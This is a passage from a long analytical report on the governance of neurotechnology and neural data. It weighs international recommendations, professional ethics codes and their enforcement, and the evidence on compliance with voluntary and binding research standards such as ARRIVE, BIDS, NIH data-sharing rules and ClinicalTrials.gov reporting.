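The March 2025 text was an unfinished draft, with rival versions of several clauses in square brackets. One bracketed passage suggests that data from the peripheral nervous system may not be personal data, although the draft's own definition of neural data covers the whole nervous system. The suggestion is also hard to defend because data are personal if someone can identify the person they describe, regardless of which part of the nervous system they come from. The wording may have changed since.

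### The UN human rights reports

Reports to UN bodies have less authority than the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, because states have received the advice in them but not adopted it. The UN Human Rights Council requested a study of neurotechnology in 2022, and its advisory committee of experts delivered *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024). The council's special rapporteur on privacy submitted a further report to it in 2025.

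In an August 2026 report on neurotechnology in justice systems, the UN Secretary-General recommended that states prohibit compulsory or coercive uses, including brain-based lie detection and software that claims to read thoughts or memories. The report also recommended that states give neural data the highest level of legal protection, with limits on sale, storage and reuse. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) summarises these recommendations.

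Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes the report's warning, based on outside research, that a court might one day hear evidence from someone's gaming headset. The warning points to a weakness in consumer privacy statutes, which mostly regulate companies and give little protection against a police demand for recordings.

The UN General Assembly, which requested the report, received it in October 2026. The Assembly could respond with a resolution, but that would not normally bind states either. A binding treaty on neurotechnology seems distant. According to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, early debates at the Human Rights Council have mostly been about applying existing human rights rather than creating new legal regimes.

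### Evidence from follow-up reports

The OECD's 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology required a report on its implementation by December 2024, which should be the best evidence of what governments have done with it. The OECD's 2025 update lists 11 implementation reports that its committees presented over the previous year, but none is about neurotechnology. The OECD's current web page on neurotechnology, *Responsible innovation*, doesn't mention a report either. One may have appeared before or after the period the update covers, but the OECD doesn't seem to have drawn attention to it.

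The OECD's toolkit lists events, including online meetings hosted from Seoul in 2020 and Zurich in 2021, and a roundtable with the Council of Europe. This list can't show whether officials learned anything at the events that changed policy in their own countries.

Even a published review might not show whether a recommendation changed what states did. The OECD, which has an interest in finding its own standards useful, summarised all 11 reports as confirming that its recommendations had been successful. Yet its report on a 1979 recommendation about environmental assessment found that some countries still had important gaps. Another report found "near total implementation" of a recommendation on export credits for poorer countries, but this measures compliance and doesn't show how many governments would have lent in the same way without the recommendation.

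States adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, so it has had longer to take effect than UNESCO's neurotechnology text. UNESCO is helping 80 or more countries with legislation on these AI principles, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), a reposted press release. Nobody appears to have published a count of the countries that have changed a law or policy because of the recommendation.

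Much of the help consists of readiness assessments, in which UNESCO and a government examine the country's laws, skills and infrastructure. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* reports that India's assessment, launched in 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, El Salvador's assessment praised the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws. The assessment did not lead to these laws, which already existed, but it may lead to later ones.

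UNESCO has also examined what companies disclose about their use of AI. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that 13% of companies publicly claim to follow a formal governance framework. Of the companies that name a framework, 53% name the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Such claims don't prove compliance, and companies may name the Act only because they have to obey it. Still, the figures offer little evidence that voluntary international texts have become companies' usual reference point.

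### Citation and causation in neural data laws

A legislator may cite a recommendation to show international support for a bill she had already written, or copy a definition from one without naming the source. Counting citations can therefore overstate or understate the influence of these texts. Dates, distinctive wording and the history of each bill are better evidence.

*Girardi v. Emotiv* is the clearest example of a binding decision on brain data that cites international texts, but the court decided it two years before the neurotechnology recommendation existed. The court also relied on Chilean law, so it might well have reached the same result without the UNESCO declarations it cited.

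The first four American states to legislate did so too early to use UNESCO's recommendation, and there is little sign that Colorado's bill drew on the OECD's. Vermont legislated after UNESCO's vote and its legislators may have consulted the recommendation, but their definition covers only data from the central nervous system. It omits the recommendation's most distinctive feature, the inclusion of data from outside the nervous system. California and Montana had already expressly excluded most such data.

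The federal MIND Act comes closer because it covers eye movements and heart rate, but three senators introduced it two months before UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation. Its drafters may have seen UNESCO's drafts, or both groups may have read the same research on inferring emotion from the body.

Texts may also be similar because the same campaigners influenced them. The Neurorights Foundation writes in *Advocacy* that it met the UN Secretary-General, and it takes credit for his decision to make neurotechnology a human rights priority. It also lobbies in the United States, Latin America and Europe. The Secretary-General's call for the highest level of legal protection for neural data matches the Foundation's position. If a future state law provides that protection, the UN report may have influenced legislators, or the Foundation may have persuaded both them and the Secretary-General.

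There is better evidence that the recommendations influence other voluntary texts. The European charter on neurotechnology built on the OECD's recommendation and follows UNESCO's, according to the European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology*. But this influence is uneven. Radu (2025) points out that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in 2024, overlooked protections for neural data, although the OECD's recommendation was by then almost five years old.

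### Empty promises or drafts of later law

Critics conclude that recommendations are empty without enforcement. *Operationalizing the OECD Guidelines for Responsible Neurotechnology*, a policy brief from Nova Policy Network, warns that the OECD's text could become "an ethical high-water mark with no tangible effect" unless governments turn it into policy. The lack of evidence of a review is consistent with this view, as is the fact that a government can adhere to the text, leave its law unchanged and face no penalty.

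The OECD's work on AI gives some support to the defenders' view that recommendations prepare the ground for later legislation. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, the OECD's AI principles became the basis for the G20's. The G20 principles are also non-binding, but EU legislators closely aligned the AI Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's.

The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which its neurotechnology recommendation cites, are an older example. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 mentions the guidelines in its preamble and includes principles based on them. But the political pressure for the Act came largely from a domestic dispute over a proposed national identity card and the expansion of tax file numbers. Similarly, the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act before legislators settled on the final definition. In both cases, the OECD influenced the law's content, but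 the decision to legislate had other causes.

Recommendations can affect binding law, so the critics are wrong if they mean that this never happens. But defenders can't yet point to a neurotechnology statute whose wording clearly came from either recommendation. This is only weak evidence against the influence of UNESCO's text, which is a year old, because Australia took eight years to put the OECD's privacy principles into a statute. The evidence is stronger for the OECD's neurotechnology text, since several legislatures have written their own definitions in the almost seven years it has been available.

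The American states may also be a poor place to look for UNESCO's influence, because their legislators already had privacy acts to amend, legal staff and an active campaign group. A country with no privacy statute and few specialists has more use for a ready-made text, and UNESCO aims its offers of help largely at such countries. If one of them adopts UNESCO's broad category of data that can reveal mental states, and its drafting records credit the recommendation, the recommendation's defenders will have the evidence of influence that they now lack.

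## Professional codes of ethics

The OECD and UNESCO rely on governments to carry out their recommendations, whereas a professional code applies directly to individuals, such as the neurologist who reads an EEG, the scientist who records it or the engineer who trains a model on it. Their professions' codes contain similar commitments to honesty and privacy, but a doctor can lose her livelihood for serious misconduct, while an engineer who breaks a computing society's code can at worst lose her membership and access to its events and journals.

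### What a licence adds to a code

Medical ethics has force mainly because the law forbids anyone to practise medicine without a licence, which a medical board can revoke. The board also needs a standard for judging conduct, and doctors have one in their duty to put the patient's interests first, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty. It needs staff to investigate complaints and a procedure for hearing the doctor's side.

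Compulsory licensing also funds enforcement. According to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the board spent about $60 million on enforcement that year, and most of its income came from doctors' licence renewal fees. It received 9,707 complaints, or about one for every 16 licensed doctors. Staff referred 1,012 complaints for investigation and closed most of the others, often because they were outside the board's jurisdiction or lacked evidence. Investigators referred 445 cases that year to the state attorney general, whose lawyers can bring formal charges. That is about three per 1,000 doctors, and not all end in a penalty.

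Boards with similar powers use them very differently. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, the American consumer group Public Citizen counted only actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise. The results, reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?* (2024), range from 1.82 actions per 1,000 licensed doctors in Ohio to 0.17 in Indiana. Public Citizen sees no reason to think that doctors behave worse in one state than in another, so it attributes the gap to the boards.

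A medical society has much less power than a board. *Health Law* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes a neurosurgeon named Austin who sued the American Association of Neurological Surgeons after it suspended him. He lost, partly because surgeons can practise without belonging to the association, and he had kept operating. Membership was valuable to him mainly where others treated it as a credential, as in his side work as an expert witness. After the suspension, his income from that work fell to 35% of the $222,000 a year he had been earning.

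### Who can complain, who decides and what is at stake

Many American neurologists answer to both a state licensing board and the American Academy of Neurology. Under the academy's *Disciplinary Action Policy*, anyone can submit a signed complaint about a member. One committee screens it, a second hears the case and recommends a penalty, and the academy's executive committee makes the final decision. The academy reports any suspension or expulsion to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before taking on a doctor. It also reviews the membership of anyone a licensing board has disciplined. A member can halt the academy's proceedings, but not the state board's, by resigning.

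A neuroscientist who isn't a doctor needs no licence to record someone's EEG. Her professional society can exclude her from membership, and often from its meetings and journals, but some societies are reluctant to do even that. The *Disciplinary Policy* of AUPN, an association of academic neurologists, calls for "an extreme amount of caution" and generally reserves discipline for cases where other attempts to reform someone's behaviour have failed. University scientists have more to fear from their employers, their funders and the research ethics committees that can stop a study. A neuroscientist who moves to a company that makes EEG headbands may no longer answer to any of these and may keep only her society membership.

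Machine-learning engineers don't have to join a professional society. The two largest they might join are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE, the engineering institute. ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, describes the 2018 version of the association's code as aspirational guidance that applies to all computing professionals, whether or not they are members. But ACM has little power over people who never attend its conferences or publish in its journals. In *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, Wolf lists the 21 members of the ACM committee that handles complaints, and believes that only four of them work in industry.

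IEEE accepts complaints from anyone with personal knowledge of a violation, but only about IEEE's own business and activities. It rejects reports about members' employers. A hearing board examines serious cases, and the directors decide the penalty. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced one such penalty, a five-year suspension for breaking the clause on harassment.

| Person and body | Who can complain | Who decides | What the person can lose |
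|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist, state medical board | Anyone | A board of doctors and members of the public | The licence to practise |
| Neurologist, American Academy of Neurology | Anyone, in a signed complaint | The academy's executive committee | Membership, with a report to a national database |
| Neuroscientist, learned society | Varies by society | Usually the society's officers | Membership, and often access to meetings and journals |
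| Engineer, ACM | Anyone who submits a complaint | The ethics committee, with a right of appeal | Membership, and access to conferences, journals and awards |
| Engineer, IEEE | Anyone with personal knowledge, about IEEE activities only | IEEE's directors, after a hearing | Membership |
| Engineer who belongs to neither | Nobody, in practice | Nobody | Nothing |

ACM, which has roughly 100,000 members, receives very few complaints under its code. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that it received five to ten a year, of which two to five were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. California's medical board oversees about 50% more people than ACM has members and receives around a thousand times as many complaints.

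This doesn't show that engineers behave better than doctors, because their misconduct is harder to detect and trace. Patients usually know who treated them, but a headband's owner doesn't know who wrote its software. ACM gets far more complaints about publishing, around 100 a year, because editors and rival authors can see plagiarism. AANS Neurosurgeon's *Medical Expert Witness Testimony and the Need for Professional Self Regulation* reports that most charges before the neurosurgeons' association have concerned testimony in court, where the opposing side has a transcript and a motive to complain. Outsiders usually can't see when a company reuses brain recordings on its own servers.

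Penalties are also less visible in computing than in medicine. People looked up Californian medical licences online 2.8 million times in 2024–25. ACM generally discloses a penalty only to those who need to know, so an engineer's next employer may never hear of it. When ACM considered disclosing more, its lawyers warned of a significant risk that the people it named would sue for defamation.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

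A code that nobody enforces could still guide people who want to behave well. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers recruited for having at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 vignettes, most of them based on real dilemmas, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

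Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any vignette. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap was at least about 27 percentage points, even before the researchers corrected for testing 11 vignettes. On the vignette about collecting user data, the subject closest to brain recordings, 59% of professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 46% of those who had not. Among students, the figures for that answer were 52% and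 35%. These gaps may be due to chance, particularly since it is easy to find one suggestive result among 11 vignettes. But a code that changed 13 decisions in every 100 would be worth having, and this experiment would probably not have detected that effect.

The control group had also heard a general appeal to ethical standards, so the experiment did not compare the code with having no ethical appeal at all. Participants saw the code once and made hypothetical choices, with no manager pressing them to meet a deadline. People might learn more from a code they had discussed at work for years, or they might ignore it more readily if their jobs were at stake.

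Research in other fields on whether codes reduce unethical behaviour is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that helps reconcile such results. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

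Real scandals may teach people more than principles do. In the ACM experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But the researchers didn't control who knew the story, so the students who recognised it may already have been more interested in ethics.

People can't follow guidance they have never heard of, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the experiment that ACM had a code. Neuroscientists have their own guidance, including eight principles that advisers to the BRAIN Initiative, a US government research programme, published in 2018. One is to protect the privacy of neural data. Nijboer and colleagues surveyed 145 people at a 2010 conference on brain-computer interfaces about consent, liability and other ethical issues. But that survey predates the principles and asked for opinions,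 so it can't show whether anyone now consults such guidance when designing a study or a product.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics, such as respecting people's autonomy and preventing harm. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that this similarity is misleading. In his view, principles influence doctors because medicine has common aims, a long professional history, tested methods and ways to hold people accountable. AI development lacks all four, so he expects the same principles to achieve less there.

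**Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to pursue that aim. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Hospitals also have to make money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting profit before patients. If regulation helps to keep interests aligned in medicine, governments could use it to do the same for AI. Mittelstadt accepts this and says that AI ethics would count as a success if it led to such a regulatory framework. The contrast between medicine and AI development is also weaker for brain implants than for headbands, because implant engineers work for patients whose surgeons already owe them a duty.

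Doctors have revised their codes over generations, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does. But a long history of codes offers limited protection, since the Tuskegee study ran from 1932 to 1972, long after the American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847. Developers of brain models can borrow neurology's rules on consent and confidentiality, but doctors wrote those rules mainly for treating and studying patients, and training a model on thousands of old recordings is a different situation.

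**Tested methods.** Turning a principle such as fairness into working software takes many contestable decisions. Doctors have ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents to guide them, while developers must often interpret the principles themselves. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle doesn't justify any particular rule derived from it. This is a strong objection to broad statements of values, but a narrower code could avoid much of the problem. For example, a rule against training a model on a customer's recordings without her opt-in consent leaves far less room for interpretation than a promise to respect mental privacy. The rule would still cost the company money, and Mittelstadt warns that companies may discard ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives.

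Negligent doctors face lawsuits and can lose their licences, whereas ACM and IEEE can't stop anyone from working. Mittelstadt also pointed out in 2019 that AI had no unified regulatory framework. That part of his argument is weaker now that the EU has passed its AI Act and several American states have passed neural data laws. But these laws mainly bind organisations, so an engineer whose employer is fined can still take the same job elsewhere.

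Medicine has all four features, so comparing it with AI can't show which of them are necessary. The Austin case suggests that accountability matters a great deal. Austin had trained in the same tradition as other surgeons, with the same aims and methods, but his association couldn't stop him from operating because it didn't control his licence.

Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He acknowledges that this would be difficult because large international teams build these systems and it is often impossible to trace a fault to one person. A voluntary licence would probably attract few people. Most software engineers in the United States could do their jobs without a licence, and when the council that sets engineering licence exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013, only 81 people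 took it before the council dropped it in 2019.

### A physician at a headband company

Suppose a company that sells sleep-tracking headbands employs a neurologist licensed in California as its medical director. She learns that the company is using customers' recordings to train a brain foundation model, which it plans to license to drug companies. The privacy policy mentions only "research".

The customers are not her patients, since she has never examined or advised them. She therefore probably has no fiduciary duty to them, although that duty is central to Mittelstadt's account of why medical ethics works. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors in non-clinical jobs are still bound by professional ethics, but that doesn't make the customers her patients. Her position would be different if she interpreted individual customers' recordings and gave them medical advice, or if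 she had publicly assured customers that the company used their recordings only to calculate sleep scores. If she knowingly left that assurance uncorrected, the medical board might treat her silence as dishonesty.

Someone would still have to complain, probably a colleague, because customers can't see the reuse. The board might then decide that it has no jurisdiction over a dispute about a company's data. It closed 1,586 complaints for lack of jurisdiction in 2024–25. Even if the board disciplined her, it couldn't order the company to delete the model.

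The engineer who trained the model is under less pressure. If he belongs to IEEE, its code requires him to protect other people's privacy and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. But IEEE would not accept a report about his employer. If he belongs to ACM, a colleague could complain about him personally. The 2022 version of ACM's procedure let officials decline a complaint when another organisation had "a more substantial interest", and his employer could easily be such an organisation.

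The neurologist can object, refuse to help, resign or report the company to a regulator. Her licence strengthens her refusal because she can argue that taking part might end her career, an argument the engineer can't make. Either of them could still be fired, and a professional society may offer little help. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* describes three engineers who found safety problems in the automatic controls of San Francisco's new BART trains in 1972. Their employer fired them after they took their concerns to senior managers, and IEEE intervened in their lawsuit only in 1975. More recently, a group of members complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* that IEEE had restricted its ethics committee, and asked IEEE to restore advice and support on ethics.

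If the neurologist resigns, the company can carry on without her, because no law requires a doctor to approve the reuse of consumer recordings. Her refusal could stop the project only if the law reserved that decision for a licensed person, as it does in many places for bridge plans. Similarly, a licensed AI developer could block the training run only if the company couldn't legally give the job to someone without a licence.

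## Voluntary standards in neuroscience and brain-computer interfaces

A technical standard leaves less room than a professional code for disagreement about what it requires, because it specifies what a file or report must contain. Neuroscientists work under several rules of this kind, most of which cover full reporting of studies or sharing of data and results. Some are voluntary, some come from journals and funders, and one is a US statute, so compliance with them can be compared.

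### A checklist that nobody checked

In 2010, a group of experts published the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on animal research should report. This includes how the researchers assigned animals to groups and whether the person measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment. Papers that omit such details tend to overestimate effects. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but endorsement alone has done little to improve reporting.

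*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger measure on 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015. The journal handled half of them as usual. For the other half, it asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page that covered each item, and told them that their paper could not advance without it. In practice, if the journal had no checklist after two requests, it let the paper proceed. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Assessors who didn't know which papers were in which group then scored the 672 that the journal accepted.

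None of the 340 papers in the control group or the 332 in the checklist group complied fully, although authors had returned a checklist for 301 (91%) of the latter. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant requirements in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only one of the 38 requirements showed a statistically significant improvement: 74% of papers in the checklist group described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52% in the control group. Authors can probably add those details from their notes in a few minutes, unlike a sample-size calculation they never made.

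Full compliance is a strict test because a paper had to meet all 38 requirements to pass. The checklist group did slightly better on most of them, so the request may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't confirm. Some requirements were also unclear. On one of the more detailed scoring questions, two trained assessors agreed no more often than expected by chance, so a conscientious author might not have known what to write.

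The trial can't show what effect checking compliance would have had, because nobody checked it in either group. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved at ten Nature journals after the journals made a different checklist compulsory, and that reporting improves when someone assesses compliance during peer review.

### Promises to share data

Many journals require a data availability statement, a note on where readers can find the data behind a paper. Authors usually decide what to promise in it. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) examined 3,556 articles published in BioMed Central journals in January 2019 and found that 96% had a statement. Most commonly, authors wrote that the data were available on reasonable request.

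The researchers then wrote to ask for the data behind the 1,792 papers whose statements indicated that it would be shared. Only 254 authors replied, and 123 (about 7%) sent the data. Some of the others may have distrusted a request from strangers. Response rates also vary between journals. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports that 54% of authors in PNAS and the Nature group's journals answered similar requests, though their replies did not necessarily include data.

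A comparison of surgical trials better shows whether data-sharing statements have any effect. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covers 65 trials from before an international committee of medical journal editors adopted a data-sharing policy and 65 from after. None of the earlier trials had a statement, while 11 of the later ones did. Five of the 11 promised data on request, but none of those five teams answered the researchers. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each period, so data were no easier to get after the policy.

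Journals rarely act when researchers fail to share data they promised. metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* describes researchers who waited almost six months for data promised in a JAMA Psychiatry paper. The journal replied that it encourages sharing but "does not mandate such sharing".

An editor could check that data are in a public repository more easily than she could check a promise to share them on request. She can open a repository link before she publishes the paper, but a promise can fail years later, and only the person who asked will know. PLOS ONE prefers repositories, but Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, found that only about 20% of the journal's data-sharing statements pointed to one. They examined 47,593 papers from the first two years of a policy that required authors to share their data. Papers without any statement became rarer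 over those two years.

Researchers can have a good reason to refuse to share brain recordings, since participants may not have agreed to sharing and might be re-identified. But an author in that position could say so in a statement.

### A file format that saves its users work

The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a voluntary standard for naming and arranging files. Researchers published it in 2016 for brain scans and extended it to EEG in 2019. In BIDS, a resting EEG recording from the first participant might be named sub-01_task-rest_eeg.edf. A second file lists details such as the sampling rate, the reference electrode and the frequency of the mains electricity, which interferes with the signal. Software can then find and process the recording without anyone asking the laboratory what its file names mean.

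Using BIDS helps the laboratory that made the recording as well as outsiders. A new student can understand her predecessor's files, and the laboratory can run free analysis programs that accept any BIDS dataset. A free validator also lists errors in seconds, whereas an author who fills in an ARRIVE checklist gets no such feedback.

OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain data, accepts only datasets that pass the BIDS validator. In 2021, its developers counted more than 600 datasets from over 20,000 participants, and more than 150 publications that had reused the data. The archive has since passed 1,000 datasets. These numbers show that uptake is substantial, but nobody seems to know what share of the world's brain-imaging laboratories use BIDS.

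Laboratories adopted BIDS only partly for convenience. OpenNeuro grew out of an older archive that was collecting scans before BIDS existed, and the US BRAIN Initiative requires many of its grantees to deposit data in designated archives, including OpenNeuro. Some laboratories therefore had little choice but to adopt BIDS to satisfy their funder.

BIDS also does little to protect research participants. It specifies where to record a participant's age, but not who may reuse the brain recording or for what purpose. OpenNeuro requires uploaders to remove identifying details, including faces from scans, but its terms let anyone use the datasets, including a company training a brain foundation model. Researchers adopt the format because it is convenient, and that convenience also makes the data easier to reuse in ways participants may not have expected.

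### Data sharing as a condition of a grant

Since January 2023, anyone seeking an NIH grant for research that will produce scientific data has had to submit a plan for what data they will share, where and when. The approved plan becomes a condition of the grant. Researchers must share the data by the time they publish or by the end of the grant, whichever comes first. They may share less for ethical, legal or technical reasons, such as the limits of participants' consent. If a researcher doesn't follow the plan, NIH can suspend or end the grant, and can take the breach into account when that person next applies.

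NIH doesn't appear to have published figures on how many researchers follow their data-sharing plans. Many of the first grants under the policy are still running, so some deadlines haven't arrived. Since October 2024, NIH has asked grantees in their annual progress reports whether they have shared data and where, so it should eventually be able to measure compliance.

An older NIH policy better shows what a funder can achieve, because the duty stayed much the same while enforcement became stricter. In 2005 NIH asked grantees to put their accepted papers in a free online archive, and they submitted fewer than 5% of eligible papers. Congress made submission compulsory from 2008, and by 2012 NIH estimated compliance at about 75%. In 2013 NIH began delaying the next year's money for grantees whose papers were missing, and submissions rose sharply. Some of the growth came from publishers who started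 submitting papers on authors' behalf, so the legal requirement and the threat to funding may not account for all of it. Submitting a finished paper is also much easier than preparing a dataset for others to use.

### A statute without fines

The US FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Sponsors generally have a year after they finish measuring the trial's main outcome. A rule clarifying which trials the law covers did not take effect until 2017. Under that rule, the FDA can fine sponsors who don't comply more than $10,000 a day.

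DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the registry's records to identify 4,209 trials that had to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%. Companies did better than universities, while US government trials did worst, with 31.4% on time. The researchers calculated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had imposed any. An FDA official told them that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance".

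The FDA still hasn't fined anyone for failing to report clinical trial results, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026, updated in November). In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA sent letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA refused but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

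In Becker's model, even a large fine deters nobody if nobody expects to pay it. Yet reporting seems to have improved. In 2019, 36% of the trials that DeVito and colleagues identified had no reported results. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials likely to fall under the law have none, while TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two recent estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers, so neither is strictly comparable with the 2019 figure.

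In March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results from over 3,000 trials. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about the FDA, think the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. If they are right, many sponsors will respond to a reminder, but a company that is deliberately withholding results probably won't. TranspariMED plans to count how many of the missing results appear.

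The law has worked much better for trials that support a new drug's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, but for all 41 that came under them. For trials of high-risk heart devices, the share with posted results rose from 15% to 84%, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

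The FDA doesn't have to search for these trials, because the company submits them with its application and must certify that it has complied with the registry's rules. A company waiting for a decision also has a strong reason to avoid trouble with the agency. But both studies compare trials from different years, and other pressures to publish were growing over that time. Trials that support an approved product also tend to have good results, which companies have little reason to hide.

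Much of neurotechnology falls outside the US law that requires clinical trials to be registered. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law exempts feasibility studies of medical devices. Several of the first human trials of brain implants, including Neuralink's, were feasibility studies. The law also doesn't cover a company's tests of a focus score on a wellness headband that the FDA doesn't regulate.

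Europe has had similar trouble with a binding rule. Half of medicine trials in Europe were breaking a new transparency law, according to a finding cited in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). In July 2026, the agency announced measures to improve reporting after 20 health groups pressed it to act.

### What the better results have in common

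| Duty | Kind of rule | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything on the ARRIVE list | Voluntary guidance, with a journal's request for a checklist | Nobody | No paper complied fully, with or without the request |
| Share data on request | The author's own promise | Nobody | About 7% sent data |
| Arrange files in BIDS | Voluntary standard | Software, when someone uploads to OpenNeuro | More than 1,000 datasets on OpenNeuro; overall uptake unknown |
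| Share data under an NIH plan | Condition of a grant | NIH | No published compliance figures |
| Post a trial's results | Statute, with no fines so far | The FDA, in few cases | 41% on time and 64% in total by 2019 |
| Post results of trials behind a neuropsychiatric drug's approval | The same statute | The FDA, which already has the trials | 100%, against 10% before the law |

Incentives, as well as legal force, help explain these results. BIDS is voluntary, but many researchers use it because it saves them work. Sponsors ignored a statute thousands of times when they had little to gain from obeying it and almost no chance of being penalized.

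Gatekeepers seem to help if they control something people want and check what those people have done. The FDA controls the approval companies seek, and NIH controls grantees' next payments. PLOS ONE controlled publication, which authors wanted, but never checked whether the checklists were accurate.

Making failures to share results or data visible may also help. ClinicalTrials.gov lists a trial before its results are due, so anyone can see when they are missing. OpenNeuro lets researchers keep a dataset private at first but publishes it automatically after a set period, so the data are shared even if the researcher does nothing. The evidence that visibility changes behaviour is weaker than the evidence for gatekeepers. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) used a public tracker to press 39 sponsors that had many missing results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance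 Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% in about three months, and the analysis had no comparison group.

These comparisons don't control for how hard each duty is. Posting a trial summary takes less work than satisfying 38 reporting requirements and exposes participants to less risk than sending out their individual records. The 7% and 41% figures therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the statute. The ARRIVE trial avoids this problem because both groups had the same duty, but it tested only a request without checks. NIH's policy on papers offers the closest comparison of voluntary and compulsory versions of one duty, though other things changed over the same years.

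Many privacy duties, such as deleting a customer's recordings, have none of the three advantages, so the success of BIDS is poor evidence that a voluntary deletion standard would work.

### ISO, IEC and IEEE standards for brain-computer interfaces

Engineers are also writing standards for brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn brain activity into commands for a computer. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee in 2022, with China's national standards body as its secretariat. In 2025 they published a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 8663, while the committee was still drafting a data format for recordings made without surgery.

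A shared vocabulary could help engineers in different countries understand each other's documents. But legislatures can define their own terms, so it won't settle whether a wristband's muscle signals count as neural data under Connecticut law.

In 2012 IEEE published a recommended practice for neurofeedback systems, which show people their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. In 2020 it published a roadmap of the standards that brain-machine interfaces still needed. It has also opened two projects: P2794, on how researchers should report studies of neural interfaces in living animals and people, and P7700, on the responsible design of neurotechnologies. Neither appears to have produced a published standard yet.

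Little is known about adoption of these standards. Companies don't have to tell ISO or IEEE when they follow one, for example by using the vocabulary in their manuals, and ISO doesn't certify products, so there is no public list of users.

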